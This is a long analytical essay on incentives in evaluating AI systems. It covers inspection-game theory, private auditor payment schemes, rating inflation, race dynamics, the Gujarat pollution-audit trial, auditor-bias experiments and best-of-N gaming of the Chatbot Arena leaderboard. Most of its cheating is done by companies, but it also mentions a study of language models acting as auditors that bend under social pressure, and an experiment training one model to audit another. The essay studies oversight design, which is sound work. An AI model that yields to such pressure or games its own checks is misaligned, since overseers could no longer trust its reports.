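No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the developer stays honest, so inspecting wastes money and the inspector stops. The developer then inflates its results, and the inspector starts again. In the only stable outcome, each side chooses at random, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

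If the inspector looks with probability q, inflating earns the developer (1 − q)g − qF on average. Honesty earns 0, and the two are equal when

q = g / (g + F)

If the developer inflates with probability p, looking earns the inspector pb − c, which is 0 when

p = c / b

The inspector checks half the time, and the developer inflates one result in five. If the penalty F rises from 10 to 40, the inspector checks only a fifth of the time. The developer still inflates one result in five, because the inspector's payoffs don't depend on F.

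In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) argued that a higher fine reduces speeding only at first. The police then notice that they are catching fewer drivers and cut back their patrols, and speeding rises again. He called the mistake of treating an opponent's behavior as a fixed probability the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island. The chance of meeting a patrol depends on how many people speed, whereas the chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people go out without an umbrella.

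He shows that rewards for good conduct fail in the same way. If an honest developer earns a bonus of 4 whether or not anyone inspects, the inspection rate in the first example falls from 0.5 to 0.3, while inflation stays at 0.2.

This makes the rate of cheating a poor guide to developers' motives. In equilibrium, the rate depends on the inspector's costs and rewards, so greedier developers (a higher g) would attract more inspections but wouldn't cheat more often. Honest developers don't lower the rate either, unless there are a lot of them. Suppose half of all developers would never inflate their results and the inspector can't tell which. Inspecting is still worthwhile only if at least one result in five is false, so the dishonest half inflate 40 per cent of the time and the overall rate stays at 20 per cent. Once more than 80 per cent of developers are honest, the inspector stops inspecting,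 and the dishonest ones inflate every time.

### Which assumptions matter

The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the inspector can't commit to a rate in advance. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Laurent Franckx, 2002) reviews the objection to this assumption, which the economists Hirshleifer and Rasmusen raised against Tsebelis. If the inspector announces a rate of 0.21 and sticks to it, then with F at 40 inflating loses money on average, and a developer that cares only about money stops inflating altogether. The size of the penalty now matters a lot, because with F at 10 the inspector would have to promise a rate above 0.5.

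*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends this to an inspector with a fixed number of visits spread over a longer period, where the other side can count the visits. If the inspector commits to its random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as some visits remain. An evaluator with money for three audits a year would therefore benefit from hiding that it has used the third.

But such promises are hard to keep. An inspector that checks 21 per cent of reports and deters all cheating spends 0.42 per report and catches nobody, so whoever approves its budget will question the spending. A law requiring audits on a schedule would make the promise believable.

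The same logic applies one level up, to whoever checks the auditor. In *Audit the Auditors* (2026), a stakeholder relies on an auditor to spot bad projects and can verify some of the auditor's work. If the stakeholder commits to a verification level a, the auditor chooses a level of effort

β = Pr(bad) · L · a / k

where Pr(bad) is the chance that the project is bad, L is the auditor's loss when the stakeholder discovers a miss, and k measures how costly effort is. With Pr(bad) at 0.3, L at 10 and k at 5, raising verification from 0.5 to 1 raises effort from 0.3 to 0.6. Under commitment, more checking means more careful auditing. The auditor knows what is coming, so the stakeholder can't quietly cut back once the auditor has become reliable.

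Another assumption is that cheating is all or nothing. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen showed that penalties do reduce crime when both sides can choose any amount of it and of enforcement. Franckx studies an intermediate case where the offender has several distinct options and the inspector can't commit. Small changes in fines then don't change the pattern of offending, but large ones can shift offenders to different options.

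His equations have an odd implication for AI reporting, which is that a higher fine for selective reporting can increase fabrication. Suppose an honest report costs a developer 10 in lost sales, a selective one costs 4 and a fabricated one costs nothing. An inspection costs the inspector 3 and earns it 2 if it catches selective reporting or 8 if it catches a fabrication, so it is worthwhile only when it catches a fabrication. If the fine is 5 for selective reporting and 20 for fabrication, developers report selectively 83 per cent of the time and fabricate 17 per cent of the time. If the fine for selective reporting rises to 15, selective reports disappear and 62.5 per cent of reports are honest, but fabrication rises to 37.5 per cent. This is because catching selective reports used to cover part of the inspector's costs, and without them it takes more fabrications to make inspection worthwhile.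 Most people would accept that trade, but a regulator who counted only fabrications would think the policy had failed.

Franckx also proves that if an inspection costs more than the inspector gains from catching even the worst offence, the inspector never inspects, everyone commits the worst offence available, and the fines have no effect. This may well apply to claims that take millions of dollars of computing to check.

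### Do people play this way?

The theory also assumes that both sides reason their way to the equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this in a laboratory experiment with 196 people in Leipzig. After earning money in a quiz, half the participants played as potential thieves, who could take money from one another, and half as inspectors. A theft brought 5 points. The penalty was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 in the other half, and some groups played the harsh rounds first. Here thieves kept what they stole even when caught, so the predicted inspection rate was the gain divided by the penalty, or 83 per cent under the lower penalty and 20 per cent under the higher one. The predicted theft rate was 50 per cent under both.

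Inspection fell, but by much less than predicted. The harsher penalty also reduced theft, and had a stronger effect on theft than on inspection. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not perfectly strategic. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) describes a later experiment with 200 people that changed the inspectors' rewards instead of the penalty. Bigger rewards reduced theft, as the formula p = c/b implies, but they also increased inspection, which the theory predicts should not change.

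So people respond to their own incentives as well as to their opponent's. It is less clear whether companies do. A company has lawyers and a strategy team, and it deals with the same few evaluators for years, so it may behave more as the theory predicts than people who played for an hour or so. But an evaluator that has just gained new powers will probably use them for a while before cutting back, which could deter a good deal of inflation in the meantime.

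Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, applied the game to AI by training one language model to solve programming problems and another to audit its answers. Their equations add the auditor's loss from raising a false alarm, which the basic game leaves out. If c is 2 and b is 10, as before, and this loss is also 2, the share of bad answers in equilibrium rises from 20 to 33 per cent. An outside evaluator incurs this kind of loss if it loses a developer's goodwill each time it investigates an honest result.

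Agarwal and colleagues also note that gradual learners generally don't settle at the equilibrium, so they had a third program keep adjusting both models' rewards. This cut wrong coding answers by 52 per cent compared with their best alternatives, though they used a small model and had the resources for only a few training runs. Still, the approach suggests that an overseer should expect to adjust rewards regularly, since a fixed schedule will not keep both sides behaving well.

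### Auditors who stop looking

Governments could leave inspection to private firms. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a proposal under which every AI company must hire a licensed private auditor and the government decides how the auditors are paid. An auditor can invest in good tools, which costs it 1 and gives it a 60 per cent chance of detecting unsafe development, or skip the investment and detect nothing. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before they choose whether to develop safely. They may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when their auditor has invested in good tools.

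There are two ways to pay auditors. A "bounty" rewards the auditor for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" payment goes to every auditor, but the government takes it back if it finds that the auditor missed something. The table gives an auditor's profit when the payment is 1.2.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, lax auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, lax auditor |
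|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, it never pays to be a good auditor. This is partly because the bounty in the example is small. With a bounty of 2, a good auditor would earn 0.2 if companies were always unsafe. But companies that can see the auditor's quality would then develop safely, leaving the good auditor with nobody to catch and a profit of −1. A bounty of any size has this problem, because good auditing removes the offences that earn the bounty. In the long run, auditors stop investing in quality and unsafe development returns.

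The vigilant payment does better because it pays the auditor for deterring offences as well as for catching them. In the bottom row of the table, a good auditor earns 0.2 and a lax one nothing. Vigilance can still decline. If companies get into the habit of being safe whoever audits them, they move to the top row, where a lax auditor earns six times as much as a good one. Auditors then become complacent, and eventually some company notices the lax auditing. Bova and colleagues simulate auditors and companies that copy their more successful peers, and in these simulations the cycle keeps some auditors lax even under the vigilant payment.

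The scheme also needs someone else to find what the auditors missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this and want governments to keep their own capacity to monitor AI companies. The inspection problem therefore remains, although the government has fewer things to inspect. Bova and colleagues also expect companies to pay more to auditors who will judge them leniently, a tendency that field experiments have tested on real auditors.

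The value of auditing depends on which harms the model counts. In Bova and colleagues' base case, a careless company develops 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, and a disaster hurts only the company that caused it. Companies as a group would then be better off with safe development once the chance of disaster passes about 33 per cent, but companies left to themselves keep cutting corners until it reaches about 78 per cent. Auditing helps between those figures, but below them it slows down risky development that the model treats as worthwhile, which Bova and colleagues call overregulation. Counting only the companies' own losses understates the range in which auditing helps. When they add harm to outsiders worth 20 per cent of the benefits, the case for auditing becomes much stronger.

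### Competition can push either way

Competition might make inspection unnecessary if rivals forced one another to be honest. Economists have modelled this in several ways and reached opposite conclusions.

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that even purely selfish sellers can have an incentive to disclose unfavorable results without a law requiring it. Suppose five AI developers have run the same safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. They can withhold their scores but can't fake them. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average score, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is then 30, so the developer with 50 publishes. That lowers the average to 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Buyers read silence as bad news, and they can work out the score of the one developer that hasn't published.

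Developers' incentive to disclose a low score depends on buyers knowing that the score exists. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but half of developers never ran the test, and buyers can't tell which ones did. Silence is then only a mildly bad sign. Developers that scored below about 41 stay silent, and buyers treat every silent developer as if it had scored about 41. Developers with low scores therefore benefit when others haven't run the test.

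The score must also be hard to fake. Sarita Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, examines what makes a company's conduct informative to outsiders. Outsiders learn very little from a statement of ethical principles, since a careless company can publish the same words. Costly signals are more informative, but Rosenstock warns that some may be too costly for a company to send and stay competitive.

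In Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp's 2009 model, the agencies that rate a financial product are honest but make random errors. The seller collects several ratings and publishes the best one, and buyers take it at face value. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of two ratings is on average 0.56σ too high, the best of five 1.16σ and the best of ten 1.54σ. Inflation therefore grows with the number of ratings collected. It is also larger for complicated products, on which agencies disagree more.

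Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro added dishonest raters in 2012. In their model, a rating agency can inflate a rating to win the seller's fee, at some risk to its reputation, and some buyers are too trusting. Two competing agencies can serve buyers worse than a single one, because the seller can choose the agency that gives the higher rating. Ratings inflation gets worse in booms, when there are more trusting buyers and more fees to win. An AI developer that picks which outside laboratory will test its model, or which of several test setups to report, is in the same position as the seller.

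Competition can also make developers less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's care. If every team knows the others' abilities and gets nothing from a rival's safe success, the leading team can take only as much care as its lead in ability. If it took more, the second team could cut its own care and overtake. When abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead among n teams is 1/(n + 1), so the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

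In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the chance of disaster with two teams falls to about 42 per cent if each values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, and every team takes full care if none minds who wins. The danger rises when teams know more about one another's abilities, which is roughly the opposite of the lesson from 1981. Some companies now allow for this kind of pressure in their safety policies, with clauses that let them relax a safeguard if a competitor goes ahead without it.

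Which model applies depends on what buyers know when they pay. If they know that a result exists, can check it and are suspicious when it is missing, competition pushes developers to reveal it. If they see a good result but don't know how many others the developer threw away, competition among raters lets the developer choose the most flattering one. If the prize goes to whoever is first, before anyone can see how careful the winner was, developers take less care when they have more rivals.

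Customers know that every developer runs coding tests, so a new model without a coding score would look suspicious. They can't see how many versions or settings the developer tried before it got that score, and hardly anyone outside the company can see how long the safety team had before the launch. More competition would probably make the same developer more likely to publish a score, do nothing to limit selective reporting, and leave less time for safety work.

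### A simulated market for evaluation

Each of these models isolates one pressure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026), discussed earlier, combines several in a simulation. Dave and colleagues modeled a market of six AI developers, one evaluator, a regulator, four types of investor, a news outlet and 51 consumer segments over 40 rounds of about a month each. Language models played the developers, the regulator and the investors, while fixed rules governed the consumers and the news outlet. A cheaper version used fixed rules for every actor.

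Each simulated AI model has a skill level in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out tasks on its own). A benchmark's score is a weighted sum of these skills plus noise, and developers can only guess the weights. Each round, developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. Consumers choose partly by the leaderboard, but their satisfaction depends on the model's true skills and their own needs. The main measure is the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs that benchmark fits best.

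Dave and colleagues compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all were private. Private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on the same three in all ten runs with language models. In the rule-based version, it narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

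The reason lies mostly in how the tests weight skills and has little to do with cheating. In the simulation, a private test uses slightly different weights from its public description. The clinical benchmark mostly tests knowledge, but the full set of benchmarks rewards reasoning more, so the developers are stronger in reasoning by the end of a run. Suppose a model has 0.7 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. A test that puts 65 per cent of its weight on knowledge and the rest on reasoning gives it 0.57. If the private version weights the two equally, the score rises to 0.60, though the model is no more useful to doctors. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only what the evaluator published, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs.

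These runs do not really test the argument by Truong and colleagues that a random private test makes a developer train more broadly. In the rule-based runs, developers could not see which tests were private. Their skills were almost the same whether the tests were public or private, and the change in scoring weights accounted for at least 93 per cent of the effect. The language models could see which tests were private and mentioned it in their planning, but they had no instructions to target the hidden weights. Dave and colleagues warn that developers with such instructions might change which benchmarks widen.

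Visible accidents also limited the leading developer's dominance in the simulation. In one run, the leader lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round after a critical safety incident, but recovered to about 68 per cent of the market by the end. When Dave and colleagues removed incidents, the leader finished four runs with 78 to 82 per cent, compared with 59 to 74 per cent in the matching runs with incidents. This fits the condition about what buyers can see, although the researchers built in the rule that consumers react to incidents.

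A small comparison covers evaluators' conflicts of interest by making the evaluator a company that sells its services to the developers it ranks. Developers pay a fee for each submission, can enter up to ten versions of a model per round and keep the best score. Paying customers also get early access, which moves their guesses about a new benchmark 70 per cent of the way towards its true weights, and those with rich parent companies get extra money for submissions. Dave and colleagues put the expected lift from N attempts at about σ√(2 ln N). This overestimates the lift when N is small, giving 2.15σ for ten attempts when the exact figure for normally distributed noise is 1.54σ.

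Dave and colleagues ran this market only twice with language models, each time alongside a matching run with a neutral evaluator. The average gap between score and satisfaction widened both times, by 0.011 and 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer with the strongest focus on safety gained about 8 percentage points of market share on average but cut the safety share of its budget by about 2 points, so it gained business by being best placed to use the paid submissions, not by taking more care. Market concentration fell in both runs, whereas it rose on average in 30 rule-based runs. Dave and colleagues say that neither of these effects is established. The widening gap is more believable, because picking the best of ten scores has to raise the published number, but two runs are too few to show how large the effect is. They also switched off the usual delay in reporting private scores,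 which makes the conflict look as strong as possible.

The researchers call the simulation "a laboratory, not a crystal ball" and use it to find hypotheses for others to test. The sizes of its effects depend on the settings they chose and aren't meant as estimates for real markets. They also set consumers' needs partly by their own judgement. With consumers who care mostly about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switch between narrowing and widening. The most convincing check of the simulation would be to predict new data, but nobody can do this because real developers' true skills and real users' true satisfaction are not observable.

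The simulation also leaves out some of the pressures that most affect incentives. It has no internal safety tests that could block a release, no companies entering or leaving the market, and only one evaluator. Developers can submit many versions of a model but can't switch to a more lenient evaluator, so the competition among raters that worried Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro doesn't arise.

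## Experiments on auditors paid by those they audit

Several of the models above assume that an auditor will be lenient toward whoever pays it. Researchers have tested this on pollution inspectors, accountants and garages, but no randomised trial appears to have varied who pays the evaluator of an AI model. The simulation by Dave and colleagues is closest in subject, but it contains no human evaluators. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), language models act as financial auditors, and a superior, a colleague or the client disputes their judgement without offering new evidence, sometimes adding an inducement such as a job at the client. The people and firms that test AI models may respond to pressure quite differently from the models themselves, so the best evidence about them comes from older industries.

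### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. Auditors must be recertified every two years, cannot audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, and low prices seemed to be the reason. A plant typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently reporting readings they had never taken.

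Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try something else. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, entered a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the rest carried on as before. Under the new system, the researchers:

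- assigned each plant an auditor at random, whom the plant had to accept;
- paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
- sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks (a "back-check");
- in the second year, paid 52,500 rupees to the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

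Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of ordinary plants, whose auditors had no warning that this could happen. The researchers could then compare an auditor's figure with an independent one for the same chimney or outflow pipe. The table covers soot and dust in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Ordinary audits | New system |
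|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

At the ordinary plants, auditors reported 93 per cent of soot readings as legal, but 59 per cent of the back-checks were over the limit. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, while the back-checks did not. If the plants had been cleaning up exactly as much as the law requires, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

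Across all pollutants, back-checks found 56 per cent of readings at ordinary plants within the limits, while auditors reported about 85 per cent. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, as the soot figures show.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit at a plant under the new system. Auditors' reports therefore depended on the terms of the job, and the difference between the systems wasn't simply due to better auditors volunteering for the new one.

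About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group. (The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant. For one common measure of water pollution it was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fifth of it is more than the limit of 30.) The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, because they had the most to fear from honest reports. The board's records show that it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times.

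### Which part of the reform worked?

The reform was one package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, even auditors who were checked would have a reason to be known as lenient. There is separate evidence for only one part, the pay for accuracy. When it began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after drifting down. Every auditor in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so this is a before-and-after comparison and not a randomised one.

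The auditors in the Gujarat experiment were paid from a common pool, but they also faced surprise re-measurement by back-checkers and had no say in whom they audited. People who apply the result to AI tend to mention only the payment. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), an early proposal for AI audits, correctly cites the experiment as showing that audits were more accurate when the money came from a common pool and not from the audited firm. Checks on auditors also matter in Bova and colleagues' model of private AI auditors, where careful auditing pays only if the government finds what the auditors missed. A pooled fund for AI evaluators with nobody checking their work would differ from the reform that succeeded in Gujarat, and no trial has tested it. The Gujarat trial also lasted only two years, so it doesn't show what happens later. Duflo and colleagues raise the possibility that the back-checkers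 would eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Bias that nobody intends

Auditors who invent a figure just below the legal limit know what they are doing, but other professionals may not. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise people, often without their noticing.

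*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors favour a company that has hired them. The first experiment used 139 auditors at one of the four big accounting firms. Each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, and those working for the investor 21 per cent. The clients were not real, and nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors were also on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The difference could still be partly luck, since a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in 27 if the employer made no difference. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not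 by a statistically significant amount.

The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, each with an agent. The agents advised their clients on price. Then each agent gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, which the clients never saw, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance. An agent who had only been exaggerating for the client would now stop. The professors' figure was $14 million. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

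Agents had some idea that their role affected their estimates, but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, when their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents were paid. Some got a fixed $9, some a share of the client's gains, and some a small fee plus whatever future business the client chose to give them. The agents' private estimates leaned towards the client in all three groups, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. With only 56 agents, about nine for each combination of side and pay, the experiment was too small to be strong evidence that pay makes no difference. It is good evidence that bias can arise without a financial incentive, because agents on the fixed fee gained nothing by favouring their clients and had a reason not to.

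In a third experiment, every agent got the fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well agents and clients knew each other. Sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. A few minutes of friendly conversation made no clear difference. Agents who never met their clients were less biased, but not by enough to rule out chance. Over half of the agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' estimates, but only a quarter were that close.

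Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may instead have repeated their public position in private because they wanted to look consistent. Unlike real auditors, the agents also faced no threat of a lawsuit or a lost licence.

These results matter for the self-interest model because an unconsciously biased evaluator and a calculating one can publish the same lenient report. An outsider who assumed calculation would predict the report correctly but choose the wrong remedy. Fines and accuracy bonuses work on someone who knows the true answer and is deciding whether to give it. In the laboratory, offering $3 for accuracy left a gap of nearly $8 million between the two sides. In Gujarat, a bonus seems to have helped, probably because auditors could improve by taking the measurements. The laboratory agents had nothing to measure and could only correct an opinion. For evaluators whose work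 is mostly judgement, preventing them from taking a side may do more good than fines or bonuses.

The accountants in the first experiment had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client, though we cannot tell from one collapse whether its staff did this deliberately or persuaded themselves that the accounts were fine. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a body to license, investigate and fine auditors, restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit, and raised the penalties for fraud. Congress did not adopt compulsory rotation of auditors, which three former heads of the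 securities regulator had requested, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. Moore and colleagues' main complaint about the heavier penalties is that they are aimed at people who know they are cheating.

### Competition among testers

If lenient auditors win business, more competition might make auditing worse. Car emissions tests in New York State are a good setting for studying this because the state fixes the price, so garages can compete by passing cars but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee of $11 to $27.

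*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Pass rates were about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional garage within 0.2 miles, after allowing for the area and the car's make, model, age and mileage. Because 93 per cent of cars pass anyway, this means that roughly one more in every hundred cars that ought to fail gets through for each extra rival. New garages, which have few regular customers, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

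The most persuasive evidence comes from a rule that treats older and newer cars differently. The test reads the car's own computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by wiping its memory, which leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two incomplete checks, but newer cars with only one, so wiping works better on the older cars. Each additional rival raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points and had no visible effect on the newer cars. If areas with more rivals simply had better-maintained cars, the newer cars there should have passed more often too.

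Still, garages open where their owners expect customers, not at random, and even a small difference between neighbourhoods could produce a gap of 0.09 points. A sample of 28 million tests removes almost all the random error but not this bias. Bennett and colleagues say that they cannot definitively interpret the results as causal. Also, nobody retested the cars, so they inferred fraud from pass rates, whereas the Gujarat team had two readings from the same chimney.

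Bennett and colleagues also checked garages that test only the vehicles of a city government, university or utility, and so have no customers to lose. As expected, these garages did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. But the estimates imply that their pass rate fell by about 0.8 points for each extra neighbour. Competition can't explain that fall, so some unmeasured difference in dense areas probably does.

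The study therefore tentatively supports the theory that rival raters can serve the public worse than a single one when the party being rated chooses the rater. It also fits what auditors and plants told the Gujarat researchers about shopping for cheap, favourable reports. AI developers probably do the same at times.

### How far this carries over to AI

A pollution limit is a number, and a second inspector can repeat the measurement. Some AI evaluations can be repeated too, since anyone with the questions and access to the model can re-run a benchmark. But there is no agreed limit on how much help a model may give with a dangerous task. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that American states and the federal government have yet to settle the criteria that an independent evaluator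 would apply. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model tried to deceive its users, a back-check can't establish which of them should be paid the bonus, and a lenient verdict is hard to tell from an honest one. Moore and colleagues chose their accounting cases for this kind of ambiguity, so their findings probably transfer to AI better than the size of the Gujarat effect does.

AI evaluators also have far fewer potential clients than the Gujarat auditors had. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the study in its first year, and a firm that annoyed one plant could look for another. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent AI evaluation depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies. If there were only five developers, an evaluator who offended one would lose a fifth of its potential clients, and random assignment would keep sending the same evaluators back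 to the same developers.

There are also too few developers to split into two groups, which makes a copy of the Gujarat trial nearly impossible. A copy of Moore and colleagues' first experiment would be much easier. Researchers could give professional evaluators the same ambiguous transcripts of a model's behaviour, tell half the evaluators that the developer had hired them and the other half that a regulator had, and compare the verdicts. This would measure only the effect of being on someone's side, which nobody seems to have measured in AI evaluators.

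Finally, the law required the audits in Gujarat, so auditors did not depend on a plant's goodwill to do their work. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30 per cent of plants filed none in each year, some because they had closed or did not qualify. By contrast, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), AI developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe too hard risk losing access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that even an independent auditor may believe that continued access depends on favourable findings. A central pool like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose would stop a developer from withholding the fee, but the developer could still withhold the model or provide it only a few days before launch.

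## Data from a public leaderboard: Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe a test of how consistently Chatbot Arena, a well-known public ranking of language models, scores the same model. In March 2025 the AI company Cohere, where most of them worked, entered one model twice under different names. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

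Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in 2025, first called LMArena and now called Arena. Anyone can type a request on the site. Two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site names the models only after the vote. AI companies quote their Arena rank when they launch a model, so the votes serve as an evaluation criterion for much of the industry. The votes and conversations can also serve as a training signal, since Arena shares some of them with the developers whose models it tests.

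### From votes to a score

A plain win rate would flatter models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, and Arena converts them to a points scale on which only the differences matter. A model that leads by 100 points should win 64 per cent of its battles, and one that leads by 200 should win 76 per cent. The method can compare two models that have never met in a battle. If A beats B 64 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, A is 200 points ahead of C.

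A score's margin of error shrinks as the model collects votes. After 1,000 votes against equally good opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Near a 50 per cent win rate, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 points of score, so the score has a standard error of about 11 points and a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±22. After 3,000 votes, the standard error falls to about 6 points. Cohere's two entries had margins of roughly ±21, which suggests that each had about 1,000 votes.

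A vote records which answer a visitor liked, whether or not it was correct. The visitors also aren't typical of the people who use AI at work. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's users skew towards software developers, and that a published set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, grew suspicious when a Gemini model from Google ranked far above the rest but did worse than he expected when he used it. He found Anthropic's Claude 3.5 among the best for everyday work, although it ranked much lower.

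### Testing in private

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. These records left out battles with unreleased models, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. When a model consistently named the same company, the researchers attributed it to that company. Models sometimes name the wrong company, so the researchers published the code names and invited corrections.

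The researchers counted 27 unreleased models from Meta in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 family, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had 16 more from Meta. Arena disputed many of the researchers' claims, but not the count of 27.

Arena published scores only for models that the public could use, so a developer could test many variants, release the one it liked best and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many variants as Arena had room for. It said larger companies entered more because they build more models.

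LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* said that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. But in its reply, LMArena promised that a future version would state explicitly that each developer could test several variants. So the practice was public, but a small company reading the rules might not have realised it could enter 27 models.

### The best of 27

A developer that enters 27 identical copies of one model and keeps the highest score is like the seller who publishes the best of several ratings. If the errors again follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores is on average about two standard errors above the model's true score, or roughly 20 points at Arena's usual margins. The table gives the average increase from luck alone, using the standard errors above.

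| Copies tested | Lift with 1,000 votes each | Lift with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

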